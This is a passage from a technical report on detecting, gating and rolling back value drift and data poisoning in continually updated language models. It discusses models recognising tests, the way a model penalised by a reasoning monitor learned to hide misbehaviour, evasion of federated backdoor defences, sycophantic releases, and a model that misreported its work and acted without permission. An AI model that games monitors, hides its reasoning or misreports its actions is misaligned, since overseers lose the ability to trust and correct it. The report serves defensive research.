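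The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed family scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 among Anthropic's models and from 0.78 to 0.83 among OpenAI's. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, but they used different transcripts, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

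The choice of transcripts can bias these measurements. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed depended on which model had written them. All the models they tested rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model could therefore seem better at spotting tests merely because of which models' transcripts the researchers chose.

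Some models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs on some tests, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower limits on how often the models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

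Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had recognised them as tests. Other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to this awareness. But Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In Kaplan's own experiments, drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others.

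For detecting drift, rising test awareness is a bigger problem than constant awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises half of the probes, the operator measures a rate of 5%. If an update then teaches it to recognise 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, and the operator sees an improvement although the rate for real users is still 10%. The operator can check for this by also measuring how often each version recognises the probes. More realistic probes help too. In January 2026, Anthropic updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, with measures to make scenarios more realistic.

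A model can also do well on a test without recognising it as a test, if its training improved its behaviour only in similar situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kaplan describes a similar result, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An operator of a coding agent therefore needs probes in which the model edits files and runs commands, as well as questions about what it would do.

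### Finding a direction for a trait

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can study those as well as its answers. Lindsey expects answers and written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

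As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving the activations along it makes the trait stronger or weaker. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, find the direction for a trait such as honesty by giving the model instructions that encourage it and instructions that discourage it. They average the activations in each condition and subtract:

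$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot d$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the averages with and without the trait, and dividing by the length of their difference gives $d$ a length of 1. The shift $\Delta s$ is how far the average activations move along $d$ from the old version of the model to the new one when both are run on the same neutral prompts.

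Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If $\bar h^{+}$ is (5, 1) and $\bar h^{-}$ is (1, −2), the difference is (4, 3), its length is 5, and $d$ is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose training then moves the model's average activations on neutral prompts from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5). The shift along $d$ is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. If training moves them to (1.4, 1.8) instead, the shift along $d$ is zero, even though the activations have moved almost as far.

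Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, also use this subtraction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can produce the vector for a trait from only a plain-language description. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or suppress it while the model runs.

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well a persona vector for "evil" could identify dangerous checkpoints during fine-tuning. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. A monitor based on the vector missed 8 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (3.7%) but raised an alarm on 64 of 251 safe ones (25.5%). An operator could use it to decide which checkpoints to test more carefully, but would waste a lot of time by treating every alarm as an attack.

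### Activations that moved before the answers did

Internal measurements would be especially useful if they revealed poisoning that didn't yet show in a model's answers. An exploratory blog post, *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, reports this in two small Llama models. Its author fine-tuned them on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was harmful, and compared their activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. The comparison used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two sets of activations.

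With 5% harmful advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they moved 45% as far. But when the author asked the models 400 open-ended questions, the language models judging the answers flagged a meaningful share only at 100%. The author then had Claude search for more revealing questions. The best ones offered fixed options, raised the stakes or gave the model an excuse to relax its standards. With these questions, the judges detected a problem from 50% harmful advice.

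The result doesn't show that the model trained on 5% harmful advice was dangerous. Cosine distance measures any change in direction, whether or not it relates to harm. The post also gives no distance between two models trained separately on good advice, so some of the 28% could be ordinary variation between training runs. The judges may have flagged nothing partly because the questions were weak. Even the improved questions did worse on the larger model than an existing set of questions about deception.

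Kaplan's later experiment supports that last explanation for one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B. As the share of harmful medical advice increased, internal measurements and answers to carefully designed questions changed together. Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' monitoring code, which measures movement along directions for particular traits rather than movement in any direction.

Kaplan's reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a different result. Its internal readings moved steadily with the dose, including at 75%, where its answers looked normal unless Kaplan turned reasoning off. With reasoning on, the answers changed only at 90%. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much, though that estimate is less certain. The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, because its written reasoning was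 about as well aligned as its answers.

Operators who test only a model's answers have to know in advance which setting conceals the value drift, but they don't need to know this if they can take measurements inside the model.

### A monitor for seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues' own monitor follows seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets and trained software to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. They then tested it on models trained on three other datasets:

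| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A monitor's miss rate depends on which traits it tracks. One that tracked seven unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one that tracked random directions missed 43.9%.

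The monitor gave little advance warning, however. Of 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the answers crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested that internal changes might appear before behaviour changes, and these results support that only weakly. They do support its other argument, that internal checks could take few enough resources to run on every update. After calibration, checking a checkpoint requires only 115 neutral prompts and no scoring of answers.

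### When internal readings mislead

Harmless training also shifts a model's activations. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether their monitor could handle this by training models on either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, sensible answers caused a shift 72% as large as reckless ones did, so an alarm based on the size of the shift would have been unreliable. The pattern across the seven traits was much more informative, and the monitor raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

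To learn this pattern, the monitor needs examples of dangerous training. When the researchers removed the datasets of harmful advice and reckless sports from the calibration data, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. An operator would have to deliberately misalign some models to calibrate it, and might still lack an example that resembled the real attack.

A direction can also lose its meaning as a model learns. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, located a direction in a model before and after reinforcement learning. The two results agreed closely in the early layers but diverged in the middle and late ones. If the true direction for flattery turns by 60 degrees, a monitor that uses the old direction registers only half of any movement along the new one, and if it turns by 90 degrees, the monitor registers none.

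The direction used to measure a trait may change even if the model's activations stay similar overall. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that a model's activations stayed highly similar after substantial fine-tuning, although some individual features had been disrupted. An operator can look for the directions again in each new version, but then has to work out whether a different reading comes from a change in the trait or in the direction.

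Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also worked less well when the training method or starting point changed. They had calibrated it on training that adjusts a small set of added weights, and it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when they updated all the weights. It failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fully solve this. That is a serious problem for continual learning, where each update starts from the result of the last one. If an early attack gets through, the monitor may work worse on every later version. They didn't test the monitor on models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Composer.

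Watching directions for chosen traits can miss changes in traits that nobody thought to include. An attacker might, for instance, make a model favour one company's products without affecting its honesty or confidence on neutral prompts. A broader approach compares all the features inside the old and new models to find those that changed most. Wang and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They found several features for misaligned personas, including one for a toxic persona. Kaplan cites evidence from Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has, which makes this approach more promising. Someone still has to work out what the changed features mean and whether the change matters.

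Hidden triggers are also a problem for internal monitoring, because the relevant activations may not appear until a prompt contains the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues leave to future work both deliberately hidden backdoors and models that recognise when they are being tested.

Internal measurements can also become unreliable if a developer trains on them. Clymer and colleagues imagine a company that adjusts its training until its lie detectors stop raising alarms, which selects for models whose lies the detectors miss. Baker and colleagues found a similar problem with written reasoning. They penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it planning to misbehave, and it learned to misbehave while writing innocent-looking reasoning. An operator can reduce this risk by using internal measurements only to decide when to investigate, and keeping them out of the reward.

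## Checking data and new versions before they go live

An update gate is a check that data must pass before a model trains on it, or that a new version must pass before users get it. Operators can use the detectors and tests described so far as gates by blocking an update if the result is bad. They need to check both data and versions, because nobody can reliably predict what a language model will learn from a batch of data.

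### Limiting what one user can contribute

The easiest check to run limits how much of the training data comes from one source, regardless of what the data contains. Bursztein advises that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large fraction of it. An operator can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give each further example from the same user less weight.

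Suppose 1,000 honest users each rate three answers about a medicine, and an attacker also casts 3,000 ratings. Without limits, the attacker has half of the total. The table shows the attacker's share under a cap of ten ratings per account, and under a rule that gives an account's first rating a weight of 1, its second 1/2, its third 1/3 and so on:

| Attacker's accounts | Ratings from each | Share with the cap | Share with falling weights |
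|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 10 | 50% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 50% | 62% |

Both rules stop an attacker who has one account. The cap does nothing against 3,000 accounts, and the falling weights are worse than no rule, because they discount honest users' second and third ratings but none of the attacker's. At the price Hearn gave in 2014, 3,000 Hotmail accounts would have cost $30. Limits like these also create demand for fake accounts. Bursztein calls the industry's widespread use of rate limits a major reason for the rise of black-market forums that sell accounts and internet addresses.

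Weighting accounts by reputation makes the attack harder. If new accounts count for a tenth as much as established ones, the attacker's 3,000 new accounts have 9% of the total weight. But attackers can hijack established accounts or wait for their own to age.

An operator could instead base reputation on accuracy, measured by how often each user agrees with staff. This doesn't help much against a narrow attack. An account that rates 49 answers sensibly and lies when rating one answer about a medicine agrees with staff 98% of the time, probably more often than most honest users do.

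Caps are still useful because they force an attacker to run many accounts, and a large group of accounts that behave alike is easier to find than one dishonest rating.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, whose dictionary attack ruined the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It measures how much harm each message does and leaves the harmful ones out of the training data. For each new message, the software

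1. draws 20 messages from the existing training data, and another 50 to test on;
2. trains one filter on the 20 messages and a second filter on the same 20 plus the new one;
3. counts how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong;
4. repeats this with five independent draws and averages the results.

The test works because the training set is tiny. One message among 21 can visibly change a filter's classifications, but the same message among 10,000 would have almost no measurable effect.

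Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven kinds of dictionary email. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures would have caught every attack email in the test and rejected no ordinary spam.

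The gap isn't very wide, and Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They didn't test whether an attacker who knew the threshold could get around it by sending more emails with shorter word lists, each doing slightly less damage.

The method failed against focused attacks, because the 50 test messages contained nothing like the one email that the attacker wanted to block.

Testing examples one at a time may also miss poisoned documents in a language model's training data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor but 100 were not, so testing any single document would presumably have found nothing.

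### What this would cost for a language model

Training a spam filter on 20 messages takes almost no time. If fine-tuning a copy of a language model on a small batch and testing it took ten minutes on one machine, five comparisons with two training runs each would take 100 minutes per rating. A developer who received a million ratings a day would need nearly 70,000 machines running around the clock. Most of the results would probably be noise anyway, because one rating is likely to change a language model less than random variation between training runs does.

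The developer could test groups of ratings instead. With 1,000 groups of 1,000 ratings, 70 machines would be enough, and each group would have a larger effect than a single rating would. It makes sense to group ratings by subject or by similar accounts, so that an attacker's ratings end up together. However, rejecting a group may also discard many honest ratings.

Another shortcut estimates the effect of an example without training on it. A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it does on an example, and the gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Simple training on a new example $z$ moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of its loss. The loss on a held-back case $v$ therefore changes by about

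$$\Delta L(v) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(v) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

In a model with two weights, suppose the gradient is (2, 1) for the new example and (−1, 1) for the held-back case. Their dot product is −2 + 1 = −1. With a step size of 0.01, training on the example would raise the loss on the held-back case by about 0.01, so the example looks harmful. This takes one gradient calculation per example instead of ten training runs. Influence functions estimate how the fully trained model would differ if one example had counted for more. They require more computation, and for large models researchers have to approximate them too.

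The formula treats each example separately, so it can miss poison that works only in combination with other data. For example, one set of number lists did not make a model answer in German until Clarke and colleagues added clean lists. All these shortcuts also depend on the held-back cases. If none of those cases concerns flattery, an example that teaches flattery may look harmless however precisely the developer measures its effect.

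### Replaying old conversations

After training, an operator may still be able to stop an attack by running the old and new versions on the same requests and comparing their outputs. In what Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new version processes live traffic but users don't see its output. This is safe for a spam filter or a chatbot, but two coding agents can't both edit the same live files without interfering with each other.

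OpenAI has started to test new models on past conversations before releasing them (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). The software takes a recent conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For agents, a further model imitates the files and websites the agent would have used.

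In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

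Some forecasts were much worse. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. For encouraging emotional dependence, the forecast was 10.6 and the real figure 32.1. Across all 20 behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were on average no better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. They did better for behaviours that changed a lot, which matter most to an operator looking for drift.

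Replay also makes it harder for models to recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised conventional tests nearly every time.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so a random sample would miss most narrow attacks. An operator could catch more of them by also replaying the conversations that supplied the new training data. Those conversations would include, for example, the one medicine that an attacker's ratings concerned or the secret trigger in an attacker's prompts. The operator would still need a check that recognises the resulting behaviour as unwanted.

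### Staged release, blocking tests and waiting

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. For changes to the instructions in a language-model application, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching errors, delays and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if quality or satisfaction declines.

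This is a good way to find faults that users notice quickly, but it is less useful against a narrow attack. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 5% of them over 48 hours is 100,000 conversations. A shift that affects one conversation in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in that sample, and if it does appear, the user may not complain.

Waiting is also hard to combine with fast learning. If Cursor held each version of Composer in a 48-hour trial but kept making a new one every five hours, about ten versions would be on trial at once. At 5% of traffic each, almost half of all users would be getting a version that hadn't yet passed its trial. To avoid this, an operator could shorten the trials or release fewer versions. An operator can also delay the data instead of the version. Staff then have time to find fake accounts before their ratings enter training, but the model learns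 from older feedback.

A blocking test stops a release if the model fails it, whereas developers use many other tests only to follow trends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new blocking tests of alignment, followed by a period of restricted use, before the company's own staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in the same month, September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) says the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults are changes in disposition, so this is a real example of a pre-release check stopping a version because of the kind of change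 this report covers. But this was a major release that people had time to study, and they would have less time with a model that is updated several times a day.

### Letting users' devices vote

Outsiders can also help check a new version. In federated learning, users' devices train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. To protect privacy, the server may see only the combined update, so it can't inspect what each device contributed. A single malicious device can use this to plant a backdoor.

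*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes having the devices test the combined model. After each round, the server picks ten devices at random and sends them the new model along with the last 21 it accepted. Each device uses its own labelled pictures to measure how the error rate for each kind of object changed from one version to the next. If the latest change looks unusual, the device votes to reject the new model. In the standard setting, the server discards the model if at least five devices vote to reject it.

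In the main experiment, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voting devices had pictures like that, so they could only notice side effects on other images. They still caught every attack and rejected just 2–3% of clean updates. A server working alone with its own data rejected 11–19% of clean updates. However, the method depended heavily on its settings, and on a handwriting task it missed every attack when the devices received half as much history.

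Andreina and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew the rule and adjusted the poisoned update until it passed when tested on the attacker's own data. These updates got past the server alone a third of the time in two of three settings, and past the devices alone 11% of the time in one setting. They never got past the devices and server together. Evading detection was difficult because each device tested the model on private data that the attacker couldn't see.

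*CrowdGuard* (2022) tested BaFFLe against a different attack, in which the attacker trains the backdoor while keeping the poisoned update close to the current model. BaFFLe failed to stop it, and the backdoor worked 80% of the time. CrowdGuard's method, in which devices compare the internal activations of each submitted update, blocked the attack completely, but it requires the server to let other devices examine individual updates. The test may be slightly unfair to BaFFLe because it used a less fully trained model, and BaFFLe relies on the model having stabilized.

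BaFFLe compares each version only with recently accepted ones, so an attacker might get past it by changing the model in small steps, unless the devices also keep a fixed earlier version for comparison. The experiments used attacks that planted the whole backdoor at once.

Private tests could also be used for language models. A company that uses CodeBot could write its own secret cases, run them on each new version and report any unwelcome change. Attackers couldn't read these cases, and many companies together would cover more subjects than the developer could. But two companies might disagree about how readily CodeBot should refuse, whereas every picture in BaFFLe had a known right answer.

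### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of the checks described here when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what went wrong. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for instance on whether it is correct and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

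For example, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes the model more flattering.

OpenAI then reviewed the new version. Its offline tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite the experts'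 unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's summary of their findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone specifically warned that the new version was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, the pre-release review detected the problem but could not block the release.

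The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that this earlier version also had some problems with flattery.

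OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

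### Why an accident matters for attacks

No attacker is known to have been involved in the GPT-4o update. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apparently came from ordinary users who liked being agreed with, so the case doesn't show that a small group could have caused the same shift. OpenAI also hasn't published how much of the shift was due to those ratings.

It does show that ratings from the public reached the reward of a very widely used model, and that a change in disposition could then pass every formal check. An attacker's ratings would go through the same channel. In the example with made-up scores, if fake votes raise the flattering answer's thumbs score from 9 to 10, that answer wins by 7.2 to 7.1 even with thumbs at 30% of the weight. Attackers don't have to outvote everyone if honest users already tend to favor the same answer.

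Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also one of the measures that OpenAI used in its A/B tests. Using the same signal to train a model and to approve it is a weakness, because anyone who distorts the signal affects both training and approval. Suppose 54% of the old version's ratings are positive, and the new version receives 10,000 honest ratings, of which 52% are positive. An attacker who adds 500 positive ratings for the new version raises its share to 54.3%, which makes it look better than the old one. The attacker would need accounts in the test group and would have to recognise the new version, which wouldn't be hard if it had become noticeably more flattering.

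### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has added some of the missing tests. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety testing for future models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. It also tracks 20 behaviours when it replays old conversations. These include emotional reliance and reinforcing users' delusions, but not flattery as such, so a model that flattered users could pass that check.

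The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI's practice has changed, because the reasons included deception, one of the problems it had promised to treat as blocking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also says that GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, is less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But OpenAI was still working in October 2026 to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

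Users don't always welcome such changes. OpenAI met so much opposition when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that it brought the old model back and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and some preferred its conversational style. A gate that depended mainly on user satisfaction might well have blocked the replacement.

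### What strict gates cost

*TactiNavi* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much a strict gate would block. The system is a language model that coaches players of a game, and its developers revised it while people were using it. When they later applied a set of release checks to 15 revisions they had already deployed, only one passed. The checks also rejected every bad revision the researchers had planted, but only because none produced a gain.

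The gate would not necessarily have blocked 14 useful improvements, because 13 of the revisions had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from the model's normal variation, and the final version was not measurably better than the first. Rerunning the first version unchanged fixed 38% of the cases it had previously got wrong, so a developer who judged a revision by whether it fixed known failures could easily have approved one that did nothing.

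Real improvements can be small, though, and proving them takes a lot of testing. Suppose an update raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 61%. An operator who tests the two versions on separate questions needs about 37,000 questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions for both usually reduces the number, but a company that updates its model every few hours will still often be unable to prove that an update helped. It could instead require only that an update does no measurable harm, but this would let through an attacker's small changes as well as more legitimate learning.

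Attackers can also trigger a gate on purpose to block good updates or data. In BaFFLe, five of ten votes are enough to discard a clean update. Even if honest devices never vote wrongly, an attacker who controls 10% of all devices can do this in 0.2% of rounds, and one who controls 30% can do it in 15%. With a centrally trained model, an attacker could stop all learning by adding obviously harmful examples to every batch, if the operator discards the whole batch each time.

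The operator can then search for the part of the batch that causes the failure. If the batch comes from 1,024 groups of users, the operator can train on half of the groups, then on half of the suspicious half, and so on. This isolates one bad group in ten steps, which take about two days at five hours each. The search works only if a single group is responsible and its data is harmful on its own.

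An attacker may also learn something about the gate from each rejection. Bursztein recommends giving people who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, and delaying whatever feedback is given. Telling users that their ratings failed a check helps honest users correct mistakes, but it also lets an attacker keep submitting slightly different ratings until some pass.

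## Rolling back and repairing a model that has been shifted

An operator who finds that a model has drifted can usually roll it back to an earlier version quickly. This is a good first response, but the earlier version will drift in the same way if the operator trains it on the same data.

### The order of the steps

A full recovery has six steps:

1. Stop the model from learning.
2. Choose a version from before the attack.
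3. Deploy that version, with the settings and stored memory that belonged to it.
4. Find the poisoned data and remove it from everything that later training will use.
5. Retrain the restored version on the rest of the data.
6. Add tests for this attack and watch for another attempt.

Learning has to stop before a rollback because an automatic pipeline may otherwise overwrite the restored version. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, faced this problem on November 18, 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to tell bots from people, and it sends a file listing the model's inputs across its network every few minutes because bots change tactics quickly. That day, a database change filled the file with duplicate entries, and the software that read it crashed.

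Cloudflare (2025) explains that a new file came out every five minutes and that only some were bad at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff wrongly suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28, and by 13:37 engineers were working on restoring an older file. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had a good file in place worldwide six minutes later. If they had restored the old file without stopping production, a bad one could have replaced it within five minutes.

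### What the operator must already have stored

Rolling back and repairing a model requires checkpoints, the training data with a record of where each item came from, and a log of updates. The log should show which data, reward model and settings produced each version. It should also show which version gave each answer, so that an operator with several versions in use can tell which one users are complaining about.

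Keeping every version of a model takes a lot of storage. If a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one checkpoint takes 200 gigabytes, and saving one every five hours for a year takes about 350 terabytes. An operator who keeps every version for 30 days, and only one a week from before that, needs about 38 terabytes. If an attack turns out to have begun three months ago, the newest clean checkpoint may be up to a week older than it would have been if the operator had kept every version.

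Data is harder to keep because conversations are private and users may ask the developer to delete them. The developer could delete the text after a month but keep a record of which account supplied each example, what the example was about and which update used it. It could then find the updates a suspicious account contributed to, but it couldn't retrain the model on honest users' data from that period.

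### Forty-eight suspect versions

At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, an operator who discovers poisoning after ten days has 48 suspect versions. If the attack caused a sudden and lasting change, the operator can find the last good version in at most six tests by checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on.

Slow drift leaves no such boundary. In the earlier example of CodeBot's slow rise, the exploit rate increases from 2% to about 2.6% in ten days, and each version differs from the one before by about 0.01 percentage points. With 10,000 test requests per version, the operator could probably tell that the last version differs from the first, but not that the 24th does.

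A version that passes every test may already contain poison. A model trained on 100 of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack could look clean, yet an attacker might need fewer new documents to compromise it than to compromise a fresh model.

Investigators therefore do better to choose the checkpoint by the data it was trained on than by its behaviour. Once they know which accounts took part, they can use the log to find the first update that used those accounts' contributions and restore the version before it. This works only if they have found the earliest accounts. If they are unsure, they can go back further, but each extra day discards more legitimate learning.

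### What a rollback loses and reopens

Retraining on the honest data from those ten days recovers some of what the rollback discarded, but probably not all of it. Users gave that feedback on answers from later versions of the model, so it is less useful for training the restored one. Some honest feedback may also reintroduce the shift. If a shifted model gives two flattering answers and a user sincerely picks the better one, training on that choice still rewards flattery.

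Old spam and fraud models also face attackers who have changed tactics since the models were trained. For example, if an operator restores a version of a spam filter from before it was retrained on spam padded with harmless text, the padding will work again. Rolling back a language model can similarly undo a recent fix for a jailbreak. An operator can cover some of these gaps with fixed rules until the restored model is retrained.

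Switching off a protective model can also do harm. On part of Cloudflare's network, the bot detector failed without crashing the software and gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

An attacker's goal may be to cause rollbacks. Suppose an operator discards ten days of learning after every alarm, and an attacker triggers an alarm every 15 days with crude, obvious poison. After 90 days, the model has kept only 30 days of learning. If the model is a fraud detector, this lost learning might help an attacker more than any particular change in the model.

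The closest research on repairing a shifted model concerns attacks on the repair process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply data chosen to make its deletion slow and computationally intensive, then ask the company to delete it, much as a denial-of-service attack ties up a server. The attack works on repair methods whose running time depends on the data, so an operator can reduce the risk by capping the time spent on each repair and falling back on a stored checkpoint.

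### Why restored weights can drift again

An attack can leave effects outside the model's weights. Many developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers users will like, and use it to score the main model's answers. If fake votes have skewed the reward model toward flattery, it will give flattering answers high scores even in honest conversations. The operator also has to restore an earlier reward model, or retrain the current one without the fake votes. False notes in shared memory can also continue to affect the model after a rollback, because the restored version reads the same notes as the version it replaced.

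Removing only part of the poisoned data may achieve very little. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents like those in Souly and colleagues' study and the operator found 75% of them, the remaining 250 would be enough to recreate the backdoor. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining is therefore much less reliable against poisoning than for privacy requests, where the company knows exactly what to delete.

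Poisoned examples that a cleanup misses do more harm when they resemble the rest of the poison. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of corrupted training data for image classifiers. Missed examples with randomly wrong labels did little harm beyond those individual images, but when every poisoned image contained the same trigger, a few missed examples could teach the new model the whole pattern. A campaign to reward one kind of flattery is closer to the shared trigger than to random errors, so an operator should expect a few missed accounts to matter.

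### Tracing the poison to its source

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace one wrong answer back to the poisoned data that caused it. The software sorts the training examples into two groups according to how each example would change the model's weights. It then adjusts a copy of the model to forget one group. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the software rules that group out and splits the remaining examples again. It repeats this until it can't rule out any more examples.

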